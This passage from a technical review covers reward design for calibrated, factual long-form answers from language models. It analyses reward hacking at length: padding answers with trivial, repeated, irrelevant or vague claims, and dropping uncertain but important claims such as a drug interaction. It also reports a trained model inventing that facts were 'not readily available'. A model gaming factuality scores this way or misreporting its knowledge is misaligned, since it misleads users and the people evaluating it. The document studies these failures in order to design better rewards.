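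Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. For each question, they sample 50 answers and compute the share that is correct. The target confidence for each answer is halfway between this share and the answer's own label, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are correct, the share is 0.6, so correct answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The average target is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, so the targets separate right from wrong answers without changing the best confidence for the question as a whole.

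Most questions are either easy or too hard for the model, so 61% of these targets are exactly 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues therefore draw the same number of examples for each target value. The model learns to write confidences from all the examples, but it learns the reasoning only from correct ones, so it isn't trained to produce wrong solutions.

They tested this with five reinforcement learning methods on 16 benchmarks. On average, expected calibration error (ECE) fell and AUROC rose for all five methods, both on mathematics and on unfamiliar kinds of questions. With the reward from Damani and colleagues, ECE on mathematics fell from 14.5% to 8.6% and AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863. On the unfamiliar questions, ECE fell from 31.2% to 18.2%, but AUROC rose only from 0.694 to 0.713. Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning was not enough, because it reduced AUROC on the unfamiliar questions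 from 0.657 to 0.612, although it improved ECE.

This account also fits Liu and Wang's results. If the model rarely writes a low confidence, GRPO has few to reinforce, even when the reward measures only calibration. DPO avoids this problem because an outside model writes the low confidences into the preferred answers. The account may also help explain why GRPO worked in *LoVeC*, which first fine-tuned its models on a verifier's grades. However, Liu and Wang also fine-tuned on corrected confidences before their joint training, and the confidences still collapsed, so a reward dominated by correctness may undo a good starting distribution.

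None of these studies applies CalibSFT to single claims. Doing so would require a success rate for each claim, but a claim about Visser's medal may appear in only 3 of 50 sampled biographies. A developer would have to match claims across samples and decide how to treat biographies that omit a given claim.

GRPO can also remove differences in the size of a penalty. Wu and colleagues had found that a model ignored a risk threshold in the prompt, even though the penalty for wrong answers depended on it. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace this to the way GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group. Suppose six of eight answers are right and two are wrong. A wrong answer loses 1 point with a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points with a threshold of 0.9. After the division, a right answer counts 0.58 and a wrong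 one −1.73 in both cases, so the larger penalty has no extra effect.

He and colleagues drop the division and limit the penalties at high thresholds, loosely at first and then more strictly. Their 4B model then abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. It had learned to respond to the threshold, but its accuracy at 0.9 was still below the required 90%. The argument applies most directly to short answers, where a group often contains only two different rewards. Long answers with many claims produce more varied totals.

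These studies train only small models. *LoVeC* uses models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, Liu and Wang 8 and 4 billion, Wu and colleagues 4 billion, and Wang and colleagues at most 8 billion. He and colleagues go up to 30 billion, but with a single decision per answer. Frontier models are used only as verifiers or untrained comparisons, so these studies don't show whether the gains would hold at that scale. Larger models might need the training less, since Llama 3 70B judged its own claims better than Llama 3 8B did in *Atomic Calibration*. But on BeyondAIME, GPT-5 without such training had an AUROC of 0.706 for whole solutions, well below the 0.883 of the 4-billion-parameter model trained with the product.

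## Padding answers with safe claims

Suppose a model adds the sentence "She was a person" to the three-claim biography of Johanna Visser. The new claim is certain, so its expected Brier loss is zero, and the mean expected loss falls from 0.126 to 0.094. Expected factual precision rises from 0.82 to 0.86. The reader learns nothing new, and the claim about the prize is as doubtful as before. Training on either score therefore encourages a model to add such sentences, unless another part of the reward penalizes them.

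Padding comes in at least four forms, and a remedy for one often misses the others:

| Form | Example | Why it scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial truth | "Johanna Visser was a person." | It is true of anyone the user could have asked about. |
| Repetition | "Visser was born in 1891. Her year of birth was 1891." | One well-known fact counts several times. |
| Irrelevant fact | "Leiden University dates from 1575." | It is easy to confirm, but the user asked about Visser. |
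| Vaguer version | "Visser won an award", in place of the gold medal | It is true in more cases than the specific claim. |

Repeating a claim is riskier than other kinds of padding because the copies are all true or all false together. Ten extra copies of the birth year would lower the mean expected loss from 0.126 to 0.066, but a wrong year would count eleven times.

### When a vague claim is honest

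None of the rewards compared earlier accounts for lost detail, so a model that assigns a probability of 0.60 to the claim about the gold medal can raise its expected score by writing only "won an award".

Liu and Wang's training prompt openly recommends this trade. In its Haymarket example, "several" deaths is "much safer and more accurate" than "two", and the finished answer mentions only "several". In a second example, about the Pech Merle cave in France, the model assigns 60% confidence to the claim that the cave's hand stencils are the oldest known, and describes them as "famous" instead.

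The first substitution is defensible, because the reader still learns that sources disagree about the number of deaths. The same example is even better on the size of the crowd, because it includes both the claim that estimates vary widely (0.99 confidence) and the claim that they commonly lie between 1,500 and 3,000 (0.85). Replacing "oldest" with "famous" is harder to defend, because fame has nothing to do with age. The model had some evidence about how old the stencils were compared with others, and the answer leaves it out.

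A vague claim is honest if it conveys roughly all the information the model has. It is evasive if the model has useful evidence about the specific claim and leaves it out, or if the user asked for the specific fact. Stated confidences should make evasion unnecessary, since a model can write "won the gold medal" and attach a confidence of 0.60. CURE lists both Haymarket claims, but its confidence threshold then removes the specific one. Someone who asked how many people died would get "several", even though the model had produced a number and a reasonable estimate of how uncertain it was.

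### Removing trivial and repeated claims

Trivial truths and repetition are the easiest kinds of padding to produce on purpose. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, pointed out that a biography of Joe Biden would have perfect factual precision if it repeated "Biden is a human" ten times. To see whether models could learn such tricks, they wrote two bad biographies of each of five people, one full of empty statements and one that repeated easy facts and listed alternatives for uncertain ones. Mistral 7B imitated these in biographies of about a thousand other people. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral 7B and the much weaker GPT-2 on the results, so that an ordinary request for a biography produced a padded one.

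Their remedy, Core, is an extra step between extraction and verification that decides which claims count. It starts from a list of "bleached" claims that are true of nearly any subject, such as "Visser is a person" or "Visser exists". A developer can write the list or have a language model produce it. Core then gives each claim $c$ a weight for how surprising it is to someone who knows only the bleached claims $h$:

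$$w(c) = \min_h \left[-\log P(c \mid h)\right].$$

A model trained on textual inference estimates the probabilities. Core then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim follows from another. A minimum share of the selected claims must also follow from the text they came from, which guards against faulty extraction. Factual precision is the share of the selected claims that the evidence supports.

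Suppose a random person has a 1% chance of having been born in 1891, a 30% chance of having won some award and a 0.1% chance of having won Leiden's gold medal. Taking the negative natural logarithm of each probability gives weights of 4.6, 1.2 and 6.9. "Visser was a person" has a weight of zero, and Core subtracts a small constant from the weights of such claims so that it drops them. If an answer states the birth year in two ways, Core keeps only one, because each implies the other. Winning the medal implies winning an award, so Core keeps only the medal claim, which has the higher weight. But if the model wrote only "won an award", Core would keep that claim and count it like any other. Removing duplicates therefore doesn't prevent a model from replacing a specific claim with a vague one.

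The table shows factual precision with and without Core. The biography scores use FActScore, and the medical scores use SAFE on health questions.

| Answers | Biographies | With Core | Medical | With Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% | 83.4% | 71.3% |
| Mistral 7B, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% | 83.6% | 4.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% | 87.3% | 1.8% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
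| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% | 39.5% | 0.1% |

Without Core, GPT-2's empty biographies score 28 points above Mistral's real ones. Repetition helped GPT-2 much less, probably because a model can gain from repeating facts about a person only if it gets at least one right. With Core, the ordinary answers score highest again in both columns, but the ordinary medical answers lose 12 points. Those answers may contain a lot of padding, or the inference model may be discarding useful claims. The comparison doesn't show which.

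In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and then appended padding. With enough padding, the falsified biographies had a higher FActScore than the originals, but this never happened with Core.

These tests used padding that nobody had designed to get past Core. A model trained to score well on Core would be rewarded for any trivial claim that the inference model failed to recognize as trivial. Jiang and colleagues say that Core can't guard against every manipulation.

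Core uses its weights only to select claims. A developer could also multiply each claim's reward by its weight, and honest confidences would remain optimal. Suppose the claim about the gold medal has a 0.70 probability of being true and the claim about "an award" has 0.85. Under the reward $z - 0.6$, their expected values are 0.10 and 0.25, so the vague claim earns more. Multiplying by the weights above changes these values to 0.69 and 0.30, which favors the specific claim.

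Weighting claims by how surprising they are would be the most direct remedy for vagueness, but surprise is a poor measure of importance. Visser's shoe size is harder to guess than her profession, so a weighted reward would favour the shoe size if the model could state it correctly. Core can also give zero weight to claims from irrelevant sentences, which helps exclude claims about the history of Leiden University, but a shoe size might still receive weight because it is about Visser.

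### Irrelevant facts in training

A model can start padding its answers without being taught to. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), whose L2RF method Liu and Wang used as a baseline, saw this happen during reinforcement learning. In an early experiment described in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

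Their reward has three parts. With $S$ supported claims out of $T$, it is

$$\frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu\, b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one by the untrained model and 0 otherwise. The first part is factual precision, slightly adjusted, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

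| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance, $\mu = 0.1$ | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.1$ | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
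| All three, $\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.1$ | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points, but GPT-4o rated the answers lower than those of the untrained model. Adding the reward for detail improved both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate against the untrained model fell to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues found that these answers contained more statements that were general and true but had little to do with the question.

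The detail reward is probably not the main cause of the padding. For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, one more true claim raises the precision part by 0.0064 and the detail part by 0.0003, so about 95% of the incentive to add a safe claim comes from precision. The detail reward may have increased padding that precision already encouraged, but the table has only one result for each reward, so some of the gap could also be variation between training runs.

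Compared with rewarding precision alone, adding the relevance judge lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%. This is the best evidence that a judge can restrain padding in training. The training judge was Llama 3.1 8B and the evaluation judge was GPT-4o, so the model had not simply learned the evaluation judge's quirks. However, a win rate reflects the whole answer, including its organization and tone, and the researchers didn't count irrelevant claims.

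When a judge gives one verdict on the whole answer, a model can also add a few safe claims without lowering its score, as long as the answer still wins the comparison. Enough padding can raise the score even if it makes the answer lose. For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, about 25 extra true claims would raise the precision part of the score by 0.1, which is as much as the judge's approval adds.

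*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found results consistent with this calculation when it examined FactGRPO, whose reward also combines counts of supported and total claims with a relevance term. The relevance term contributed little, and the reward rose with the number of true claims that did not address the prompt. For every method that gives long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained such filler. This figure alone doesn't prove that training caused the filler, but the reward did not discourage it. The study also rescored answers with a relevance filter. Such a filter judges each claim separately, so irrelevant claims don't get credit just because the rest of the answer is good.

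CURE uses a relevance check and subtracts 0.6 from the reward for each claim. The deduction doesn't discourage padding, because a claim that is certain to be true still adds 0.4 overall. The relevance check is stricter than L2RF's, since an answer that fails it gets a reward of −1 however many true claims it contains. If an answer with 20 claims that are 84.4% accurate passes the check, its expected reward is about 4.9. Adding ten claims that are certain to be true would raise this to about 8.9 if the answer still passes. If the original answer always passes, padding raises the expected reward as long as the padded version passes at least about 60% of the time.

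It's hard to say how often a padded answer would get past the judge. The judge's prompt asks which of two answers follows the user's instructions better and has higher quality, and it doesn't mention padding. Liu and Wang report that training on their three checks improved relevance more than verifiability or faithfulness, but they used Llama 3.1 8B both to give the rewards and to measure the improvement. Their fine-tuning examples also encouraged long answers with many claims, because the prompt asked for 20 or more claims if possible and they kept the longest correctly formatted answer out of five samples.

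Limiting length is simpler, but it penalizes words rather than uninformative claims. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a penalty for long or redundant answers, alongside a reward for answers that people would prefer. A length penalty should discourage repetition, but "She was a person" is only four words, so it adds a smaller penalty than a sentence about her gold medal. Chen and colleagues also tried controlling length when they trained with DPO, by using only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most about 10%. Precision rose to 67.8%, but the win rate was 37.8%, so controlling length did not preserve the quality of the answers.

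### Why counting supported facts doesn't help

Precision favours short answers as well as padded ones, and researchers have mostly worried about the short ones. SAFE's measure, F1@K, addresses them by setting a target of $K$ supported facts. Recall is the number of supported facts divided by $K$, up to a maximum of 1, and the score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K},$$

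where $P$ is precision. Any $K$ supported facts count as full recall, whether or not they are the facts the user needed.

With $K = 20$, a biography with ten claims, eight of them supported, has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.40 and an F1@K score of 0.53. Adding twelve trivial true claims would give it 20 supported claims out of 22, full recall and a score of 0.95. A biography with 20 substantial claims, 18 of them supported, would score only 0.90. So F1@K rewards padding more than precision alone does, at least until the answer reaches $K$ supported claims.

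Chen and colleagues object to this kind of recall for a different reason. In VERISCORE's version, $K$ is the median number of claims per answer in a dataset, which they argue doesn't reflect how many facts a question calls for. Without the upper limit, recall can exceed 1. They report the number of supported claims instead, which avoids an arbitrary constant but rewards padding without limit. Their win rate reveals this problem. A better measure of recall needs a reference set that specifies which facts belong in the answer.

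### How padding flatters calibration

Padding also improves the metrics researchers use to judge stated confidences. For example, suppose a model makes 100 doubtful claims, of which 60 are true, and states a confidence of 0.9 for every one. It is badly overconfident, and its confidences don't separate the true claims from the false ones. If it adds 100 trivial truths with a confidence of 1, its calibration error falls from 0.3 to 0.15 and its AUROC rises from 0.5 to about 0.81, although its confidences in the doubtful claims haven't changed.

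| Claims | Precision | ECE | Brier loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 doubtful claims | 60% | 0.30 | 0.330 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus 100 trivial truths | 80% | 0.15 | 0.165 | 0.81 |

Calibration error and Brier loss halve because half of the claims now contribute nothing to them. AUROC rises because most of the true claims are now trivial and rank above every false claim. The confidences in the doubtful claims are as useless as before.

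The effect on AUROC matters because Liu and Wang give that metric the most weight. A model can raise its AUROC by padding, though not by always stating its average accuracy. Comparing the model's Brier loss with that of a constant confidence doesn't correct for padding either. On the doubtful claims alone, a constant 0.6 would have a loss of 0.24, compared with the model's 0.33. After padding, the best constant has a loss of 0.16, and the model nearly matches it.

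One solution is to compare models on the same fixed text, as *LoVeC* does with its iterative tagging. If a model's rank correlation is higher on its own text than on the fixed text, this could mean that it has learned to write sentences that are easier to score. On WildHallucinations, this gap was 6.1 points after GRPO and 7.7 points after fine-tuning alone, so reinforcement learning did not widen it there. On biographies, the gap was slightly larger after GRPO, at 4.0 points compared with 2.9 after fine-tuning alone.

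### A test for reward hacking

*LoVeC* also checks directly for reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The researchers compared the semantic diversity and vocabulary richness of answers from the trained and untrained versions of Llama 3 8B. Semantic diversity is the average difference in meaning between the sentences of an answer, as measured by a separate language model. Vocabulary richness is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

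| Model | Words per answer | Factuality | Semantic diversity | Vocabulary richness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 134.3 | 0.72 | 0.569 | 0.573 |
| Fine-tuned | 132.3 | 0.73 | 0.537 | 0.574 |
| GRPO | 130.6 | 0.73 | 0.569 | 0.567 |
| DPO | 133.5 | 0.74 | 0.540 | 0.534 |

They also read 100 answers from each reinforcement learning method and found no systematic repetition, copying of the prompt or collapse into a template. They concluded that there was no evidence of reward hacking.

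The test is convincing for repetition, because a model that kept restating a person's birth year would have lower diversity and a poorer vocabulary. The DPO model's vocabulary shrank by 7%, but its training pairs contained the same sentences with different scores, so they did not reward padding. The GRPO model barely changed on any measure, even though GRPO rewards some sentences more than others.

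The test is much weaker for the other forms of padding. "She was a person", "She lived in Europe" and "She had parents" differ in meaning and use varied words. Facts about the history of Leiden would raise semantic diversity, because they change the subject. A vague sentence can be as long as a specific one. The researchers don't report whether the people who read the 100 answers looked for any of this. They mention informativeness in the main text as a secondary goal of the reward, but the printed reward code has no term for it.

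The factuality column offers some indirect evidence about padding. If GRPO had replaced average sentences with ones that were certain to be true, factuality would have risen. It rose only from 0.72 to 0.73, so at most about 4% of sentences could have changed this way, or perhaps 7% allowing for rounding. Heavier padding would be possible only if the other sentences had become less accurate at the same time. Nothing in the published results suggests that they did, but it can't be ruled out, because the reward is also high for a known falsehood given a confidence score of 0.

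Core could provide a more direct test. The researchers could run it on the answers from before and after training and compare the share of claims it discards as trivial or repeated. Checking each claim for relevance would catch facts about the wrong subject. Vague replacements would be the hardest to find, since someone would have to compare the answers to each prompt to see whether numbers, names and dates had been replaced by words like "several".

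## Leaving out uncertain but important content

The same scores that encourage padding can also lead a model to leave out claims the user needs, because an omitted claim has no confidence, label or loss. Dropping the claim about the prize (confidence 0.60) from Johanna Visser's biography lowers the mean expected Brier loss from 0.126 to 0.069 and raises expected precision from 0.817 to 0.925. Both scores improve by the same amount even if the user only wanted to know what Visser had won.

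A model that doubts a claim can respond in three ways:

| Response | In the biography | Effect on a claim-level score |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim with low confidence | "She may have won the university's gold medal (0.60)." | Adds a claim with an expected Brier loss of 0.24 |
| Omit it silently | Nothing | None |
| Say that it is unknown | "I don't know whether she won any prizes." | Usually none |

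The last row says "usually" because the effect depends on the wording. Extractors such as VERISCORE keep statements about events and states that someone could check, so they drop remarks about the model's own knowledge. Admitting a gap with such a remark therefore doesn't change the score. But "It is not known whether Visser won any prizes" is a claim about the historical record. If the extractor keeps it, the verifier will probably find no source that supports it and label it 0, which makes the score lower than if the sentence had been left out.

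Claim-level scoring doesn't check whether such admissions are honest, either. The model that padded its answer about Leon Wildes also wrote that details of his work were "not readily available", with no evident basis other than its own lack of information.

### A possible drug interaction

The harm from an omission depends on what the reader does with the answer. Suppose someone who takes a blood thinner asks for an overview of a herbal supplement. The model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the claim that the supplement makes the blood thinner act too strongly. Under the reward $z - 0.6$, including the claim has an expected value of −0.30, so the model expects a higher score if it leaves the claim out. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would also remove it.

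For the reader, let the harm from an actual interaction be 100 units and the cost of asking a pharmacist 1 unit, and assume that asking prevents the harm. These figures are only illustrative. If the answer doesn't mention the interaction, the reader takes both products and has an expected loss of $0.30 \times 100 = 30$. If the answer mentions it with a confidence of 0.30 and the reader asks, the loss is 1. When only a share $a$ of readers respond to the warning, the average loss is

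$$a \times 1 + (1-a) \times 30 = 30 - 29a .$$

Even if nine in ten readers ignore the warning, the average falls from 30 to 27.1. In general, if the burden of asking is $C$ and the harm is $H$, a reader with no other information should ask whenever $p$ exceeds $C/H$, which is 0.01 here.

Warnings can also cause harm. Suppose 10% of readers ignore this one, 80% ask a pharmacist, and 10% stop taking the blood thinner without asking anyone, with an expected loss of 50 units for each reader who stops. The average loss is then 8.8 units, still far below the 30 expected without the warning. If all the other readers asked a pharmacist, about 59% would have to stop their medicine before leaving out the warning became the better choice.

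If the interaction caused only mild stomach trouble, with a harm of 2 units, the expected harm would be 0.6 units from silence and 1 unit from asking. The model could then reasonably leave the claim out. The expected Brier loss for an honest report is 0.21 in both cases, because it depends on the probability of harm but not on its severity.

"I don't know whether it interacts with blood thinners" would also send a careful reader to the pharmacist, but it is less useful to a reader who has to decide alone, because that reader needs a probability. If the supplement is worth 20 units to them, a 0.30 probability of an interaction is a reason to avoid it, but a 0.10 probability is not.

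### Importance weights on the wrong list

An obvious repair is to give important claims more weight. But if the weights apply only to claims the model makes, they can increase the incentive to omit. Suppose the claim about Visser's prize has a weight of 5 and the other two have a weight of 1. The weighted mean Brier loss is

$$\frac{0.0475 + 0.09 + 5 \times 0.24}{7} = 0.191 .$$

Without the prize it is still 0.069. Weighting has more than doubled the gain from dropping the prize, from 0.057 to 0.122.

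Weights don't help when claim scores are summed, either. Multiplying $z - 0.6$ by a weight of 10 changes the expected score of the drug interaction claim from −0.30 to −3. A positive weight can't change the sign, so leaving the claim out still gives a higher expected score. Weights are useful only for choosing between claims that already raise the expected score, such as the gold medal and the vaguer "award" in the previous section.

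Leaving out a fact lowers the score only if the weights belong to a list of facts that exists independently of the answer. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) builds such a list from retrieved documents. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and again for how central it is to the topic. Weighted recall is the total weight of the facts that the answer covers, divided by the total weight of the list. If Visser's list contained the same three facts, with a weight of 5 for the medal and 1 for each of the others, leaving out the medal would reduce weighted recall from 1 to 0.29, and unweighted recall to 0.67. An answer that admits it is missing a fact gets the same weighted recall as one that omits the fact without saying so, since neither covers it.

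### What CURE's two settings control

CURE omits claims at two points. The training penalty $\varepsilon$ affects which claims the model learns to write, and the confidence threshold $\tau$ removes claims from the finished list. Liu and Wang trained models with $\varepsilon$ at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, then applied thresholds from 0 to 0.8 to each. For each $\varepsilon$, they plotted a curve of average accuracy on three benchmarks against recall on a fourth, FactRBench, which comes with reference claims. Along each curve, raising $\tau$ increases accuracy and lowers recall without retraining.

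The curve for $\varepsilon = 0.6$ was the best overall, while recall fell at $\varepsilon = 1$. Liu and Wang explain this as a balance between correctness and coverage. The rewards for an answer with 20 claims, 16 of them true, show what the balance involves:

| $\varepsilon$ | True claim | False claim | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0 | +16 |
| 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.6 | +4 |
| 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
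| 1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the reward is minus the number of false claims. An answer that fails the checks on format or relevance gets −1, which is better than the −4 for this mostly accurate answer. Training then favours whichever answer has the fewest errors, and short answers usually have fewer.

With $\varepsilon = 0$, false claims carry no penalty, so the threshold $\tau$ has to remove them all. CURE's confidences are not good enough for that. On FactBench their AUROC was 0.667, so a false claim had the higher confidence in about a third of comparisons with a true one. A moderate penalty probably works best because it discourages weak guesses, leaving fewer for the threshold to remove. Too high a penalty stops the model from writing some useful claims, and the threshold can't restore them because it can only delete claims.

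The accuracy and recall in these curves come from different benchmarks, so the curves don't show the trade-off between the two within any one set of answers. But Liu and Wang report that CURE beat both the untrained model and L2RF in every viable setting, so the gain in accuracy probably didn't come from omission alone.

CURE creates its first training examples by prompting the model to list every claim, however low its confidence. This is a good safeguard because a system can then inspect what the filter deletes. But the reward used later in training discourages listing low-confidence claims. A claim with 0.30 confidence lowers the reward by 0.30 on average, even if the filter would have removed it before the reader saw it.

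### A reward for answers without errors

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. A verifier compares the whole answer with retrieved documents. The reward is 0 if anything in the answer contradicts them and 1 otherwise. Training is two to four times faster than with a VERISCORE reward because the answer doesn't have to be split into claims.

Like the single label for a whole answer discussed earlier, this reward gives no incentive to include anything. If the verifier catches every error, leaving the prize out of Visser's biography raises the expected reward from 0.513 to 0.855, and an empty answer gets 1. Saying that the prize is unknown also gives 0.855. The verifier checks only for contradictions, so it would also pass an invented medal that no document mentions.

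A separate penalty for drifting away from the model's original behaviour keeps the model from saying nothing. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made this penalty too weak, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

With a suitable penalty, Qwen3 8B made about 16 fewer false claims per biography, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Total claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6. In AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to general requests, its length-adjusted win rate fell only from 54.7% to 53.9%. Training with a VERISCORE reward instead reduced it to 42.2%.

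When the model could answer "I don't know" to questions from the trivia set PopQA, it declined 55.2% of them after training. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% of all questions to 26.8%. The published rates imply that correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%, so the model avoided about 18 wrong answers for each correct one it lost. It could still produce those correct answers, since its accuracy was 20.6% when Chen, Asai and colleagues required it to guess, compared with 20.2% before training.

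These results strongly support leaving claims out, but they are based on counts of facts, regardless of what the facts are about. A model could still average 8.6 correct claims per biography after replacing a claim about a prize the person won with one about where they lived.

### Calibration-Aware Generation

*Only Say What You Know* introduced Calibration-Aware Generation in May 2026. The method lets a model explore doubtful ideas in its private reasoning but keeps most of them out of the answer. To build training examples, the researchers take a model's own reasoning and answer to a question. They use VERISCORE to compute the share of supported claims in each reasoning step, and label steps above a cut-off "reliable". GPT-5 then rewrites the answer so that its facts come only from reliable steps, and softens or omits the rest. In a check of 1,000 answers, rewriting raised the average factuality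 score from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the rewritten answers contained only information from the original reasoning and answer.

Fine-tuning on about 5,000 prompts teaches the model to label its own steps and write the shorter answer. For smaller models, the researchers add a round of distillation. The small model writes an answer and learns from the word-by-word predictions of a larger model that already has this fine-tuning.

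They compared the method with several others, including their own run of the binary reward. These are averages over five benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3 8B, precision | Recall | Llama 3.1 8B, precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 79.4% | 62.9% | 67.7% |
| Refusing when unsure | 32.5% | 32.1% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| VERISCORE reward | 60.3% | 78.0% | 63.0% | 80.6% |
| Binary reward | 62.7% | 76.2% | 62.6% | 81.0% |
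| Calibration-Aware Generation | 70.8% | 73.1% | 70.4% | 79.0% |
| The same, with distillation | 69.7% | 76.8% | – | – |

Fine-tuning Qwen3 8B raised precision by 10.6 points but lowered recall by 6.4 points. Distillation recovered over half of the lost recall. For Llama, recall rose by 11 points, though it rose slightly more under both reinforcement learning rewards. Refusing whole questions did badly on both measures because an answer with no supported claims scores zero.

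The recall column understates how much the answers shrank. The three Qwen3 models' final answers became 56% to 63% shorter. Recall is the capped measure from F1@K, so if $K$ is 20, an answer that goes from 40 supported claims to 20 still has full recall. Some of the deleted text was surely false or redundant, but a reader could lose many true facts without any change in this measure.

The binary reward also improved accuracy much less in *Only Say What You Know* than in the study that introduced it. In that earlier study, Chen, Asai and colleagues reduced Qwen3 8B's share of incorrect claims on biographies from 76.2% to 45.8%. In *Only Say What You Know*, the same kind of training left precision on biographies at about 30%. The two studies used different evidence and verifiers, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, so their training runs probably differed in some important way.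 This comparison is therefore a poor basis for ranking the two methods.

The researchers tried cut-offs from 0.2 to 0.6 for the "reliable" label and got the best results at about 0.4 to 0.5. They justify a cut-off with a simple calculation. A correct statement is worth $u_1$, a wrong one costs $u_2$, and an omission is worth 0. Including a statement then pays when its probability of being correct is at least

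$$\tau^* = \frac{u_2}{u_1 + u_2} .$$

The zero for omissions is the weak point, because it applies equally to a shoe size and a drug interaction. If leaving out a true statement costs $m$, silence has an expected value of $-pm$, and the condition becomes

$$p \ge \frac{u_2}{u_1 + u_2 + m} .$$

With $u_1 = u_2 = 1$, the cut-off is 0.5 when $m = 0$ and 0.1 when $m = 8$, so the possible interaction at 0.30 stays in the answer if $m = 8$. A single cut-off for all content can't keep that claim while dropping a claim with $m = 0$ at the same confidence, however well calibrated the model is.

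### Other measurements of lost content

Some training methods reduce the number of correct facts in an answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the one with the highest precision. Precision rose by 10.9 points, but supported claims fell from 23.5 per answer to 17.5. The selection rule helps explain the loss, since writing one correct fact is much easier than writing fifty without an error. Reinforcement learning with their relevance judge then raised the number to 29.0, so training for factuality doesn't have to make answers less detailed.

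Models also omit a great deal without such training. Jafari and colleagues tested six models against facts from retrieved documents. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 28 claims per biography but covered only 9.1% of the reference facts, or about one out of an average of 11.4. It covered 42.6% on LongFact. They conclude that models do substantially better on precision than on recall, although three of the six had higher recall than precision on LongFact.

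Not all of these gaps matter. In the biography test, only 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's claims were supported, which suggests that the retrieved documents contained different information from the answers. Jafari and colleagues also report that models generally cover highly important facts better than the full list of facts. A raw recall figure therefore probably overstates how much omissions matter to readers.

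### When omission serves the reader

The original Qwen3 8B wrote biographies in which about 21 of 30 claims were incorrect. Giving each a low confidence would be accurate, but few readers would want to sort through the result. A biography with 14 claims, about 9 correct, is better. Readers may also ignore the numbers, or remember a doubtful claim and forget that it was doubtful. Every extra warning takes attention from the others, so a long list of weak possibilities could cause readers to miss the interaction that matters.

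There is some evidence that readers welcome such information. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025), Do, Ostrand and colleagues ran two experiments with 208 participants in total. People preferred and trusted a design that coloured every phrase by its factuality score, and found the answer easier to check than one without colours. These results are ratings, so they don't establish that people made better decisions.

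*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared showing doubtful content with hiding it. Of its four designs, one highlighted the less factual parts of an answer, one highlighted the more factual parts, one removed doubtful content, and one made it vague. The experiment, which had 148 participants, mainly tested how each design affected trust. Trust alone doesn't show whether omission is good for readers, because someone who doesn't know that a warning is missing has no reason to trust the answer less.

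Leaving out a claim can also mislead readers by making the rest of the answer look complete. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which describes a tool for highlighting fallacies in online texts, discusses the implied truth effect, in which people judge content without a warning to be more accurate than it is. Omissions could have a similar effect. If an overview lists three drug interactions and leaves out a fourth, a reader may reasonably conclude there are only three.

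Leaving out uncertain content is defensible when the content is unimportant to the reader or when the answer discloses the omission. Developers of a filter often can't judge importance, since an award that is a minor detail to one user may be exactly what another asked about. Disclosure is easier, at least for systems like CURE that list claims before filtering them. For example, the final text could mention that the model found weak evidence of an interaction with blood thinners and left out the details. A general notice that some information may be missing would be much less useful, because it would be true of every answer.

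## How the division into claims changes the score

The calculations so far took the list of claims as given. But a sentence can become one claim or several, and its score changes with the division even if nobody alters a word of the text. The sentence "She studied physics in Leiden" from Johanna Visser's biography counted until now as a single claim. An extractor could also make three claims of it:

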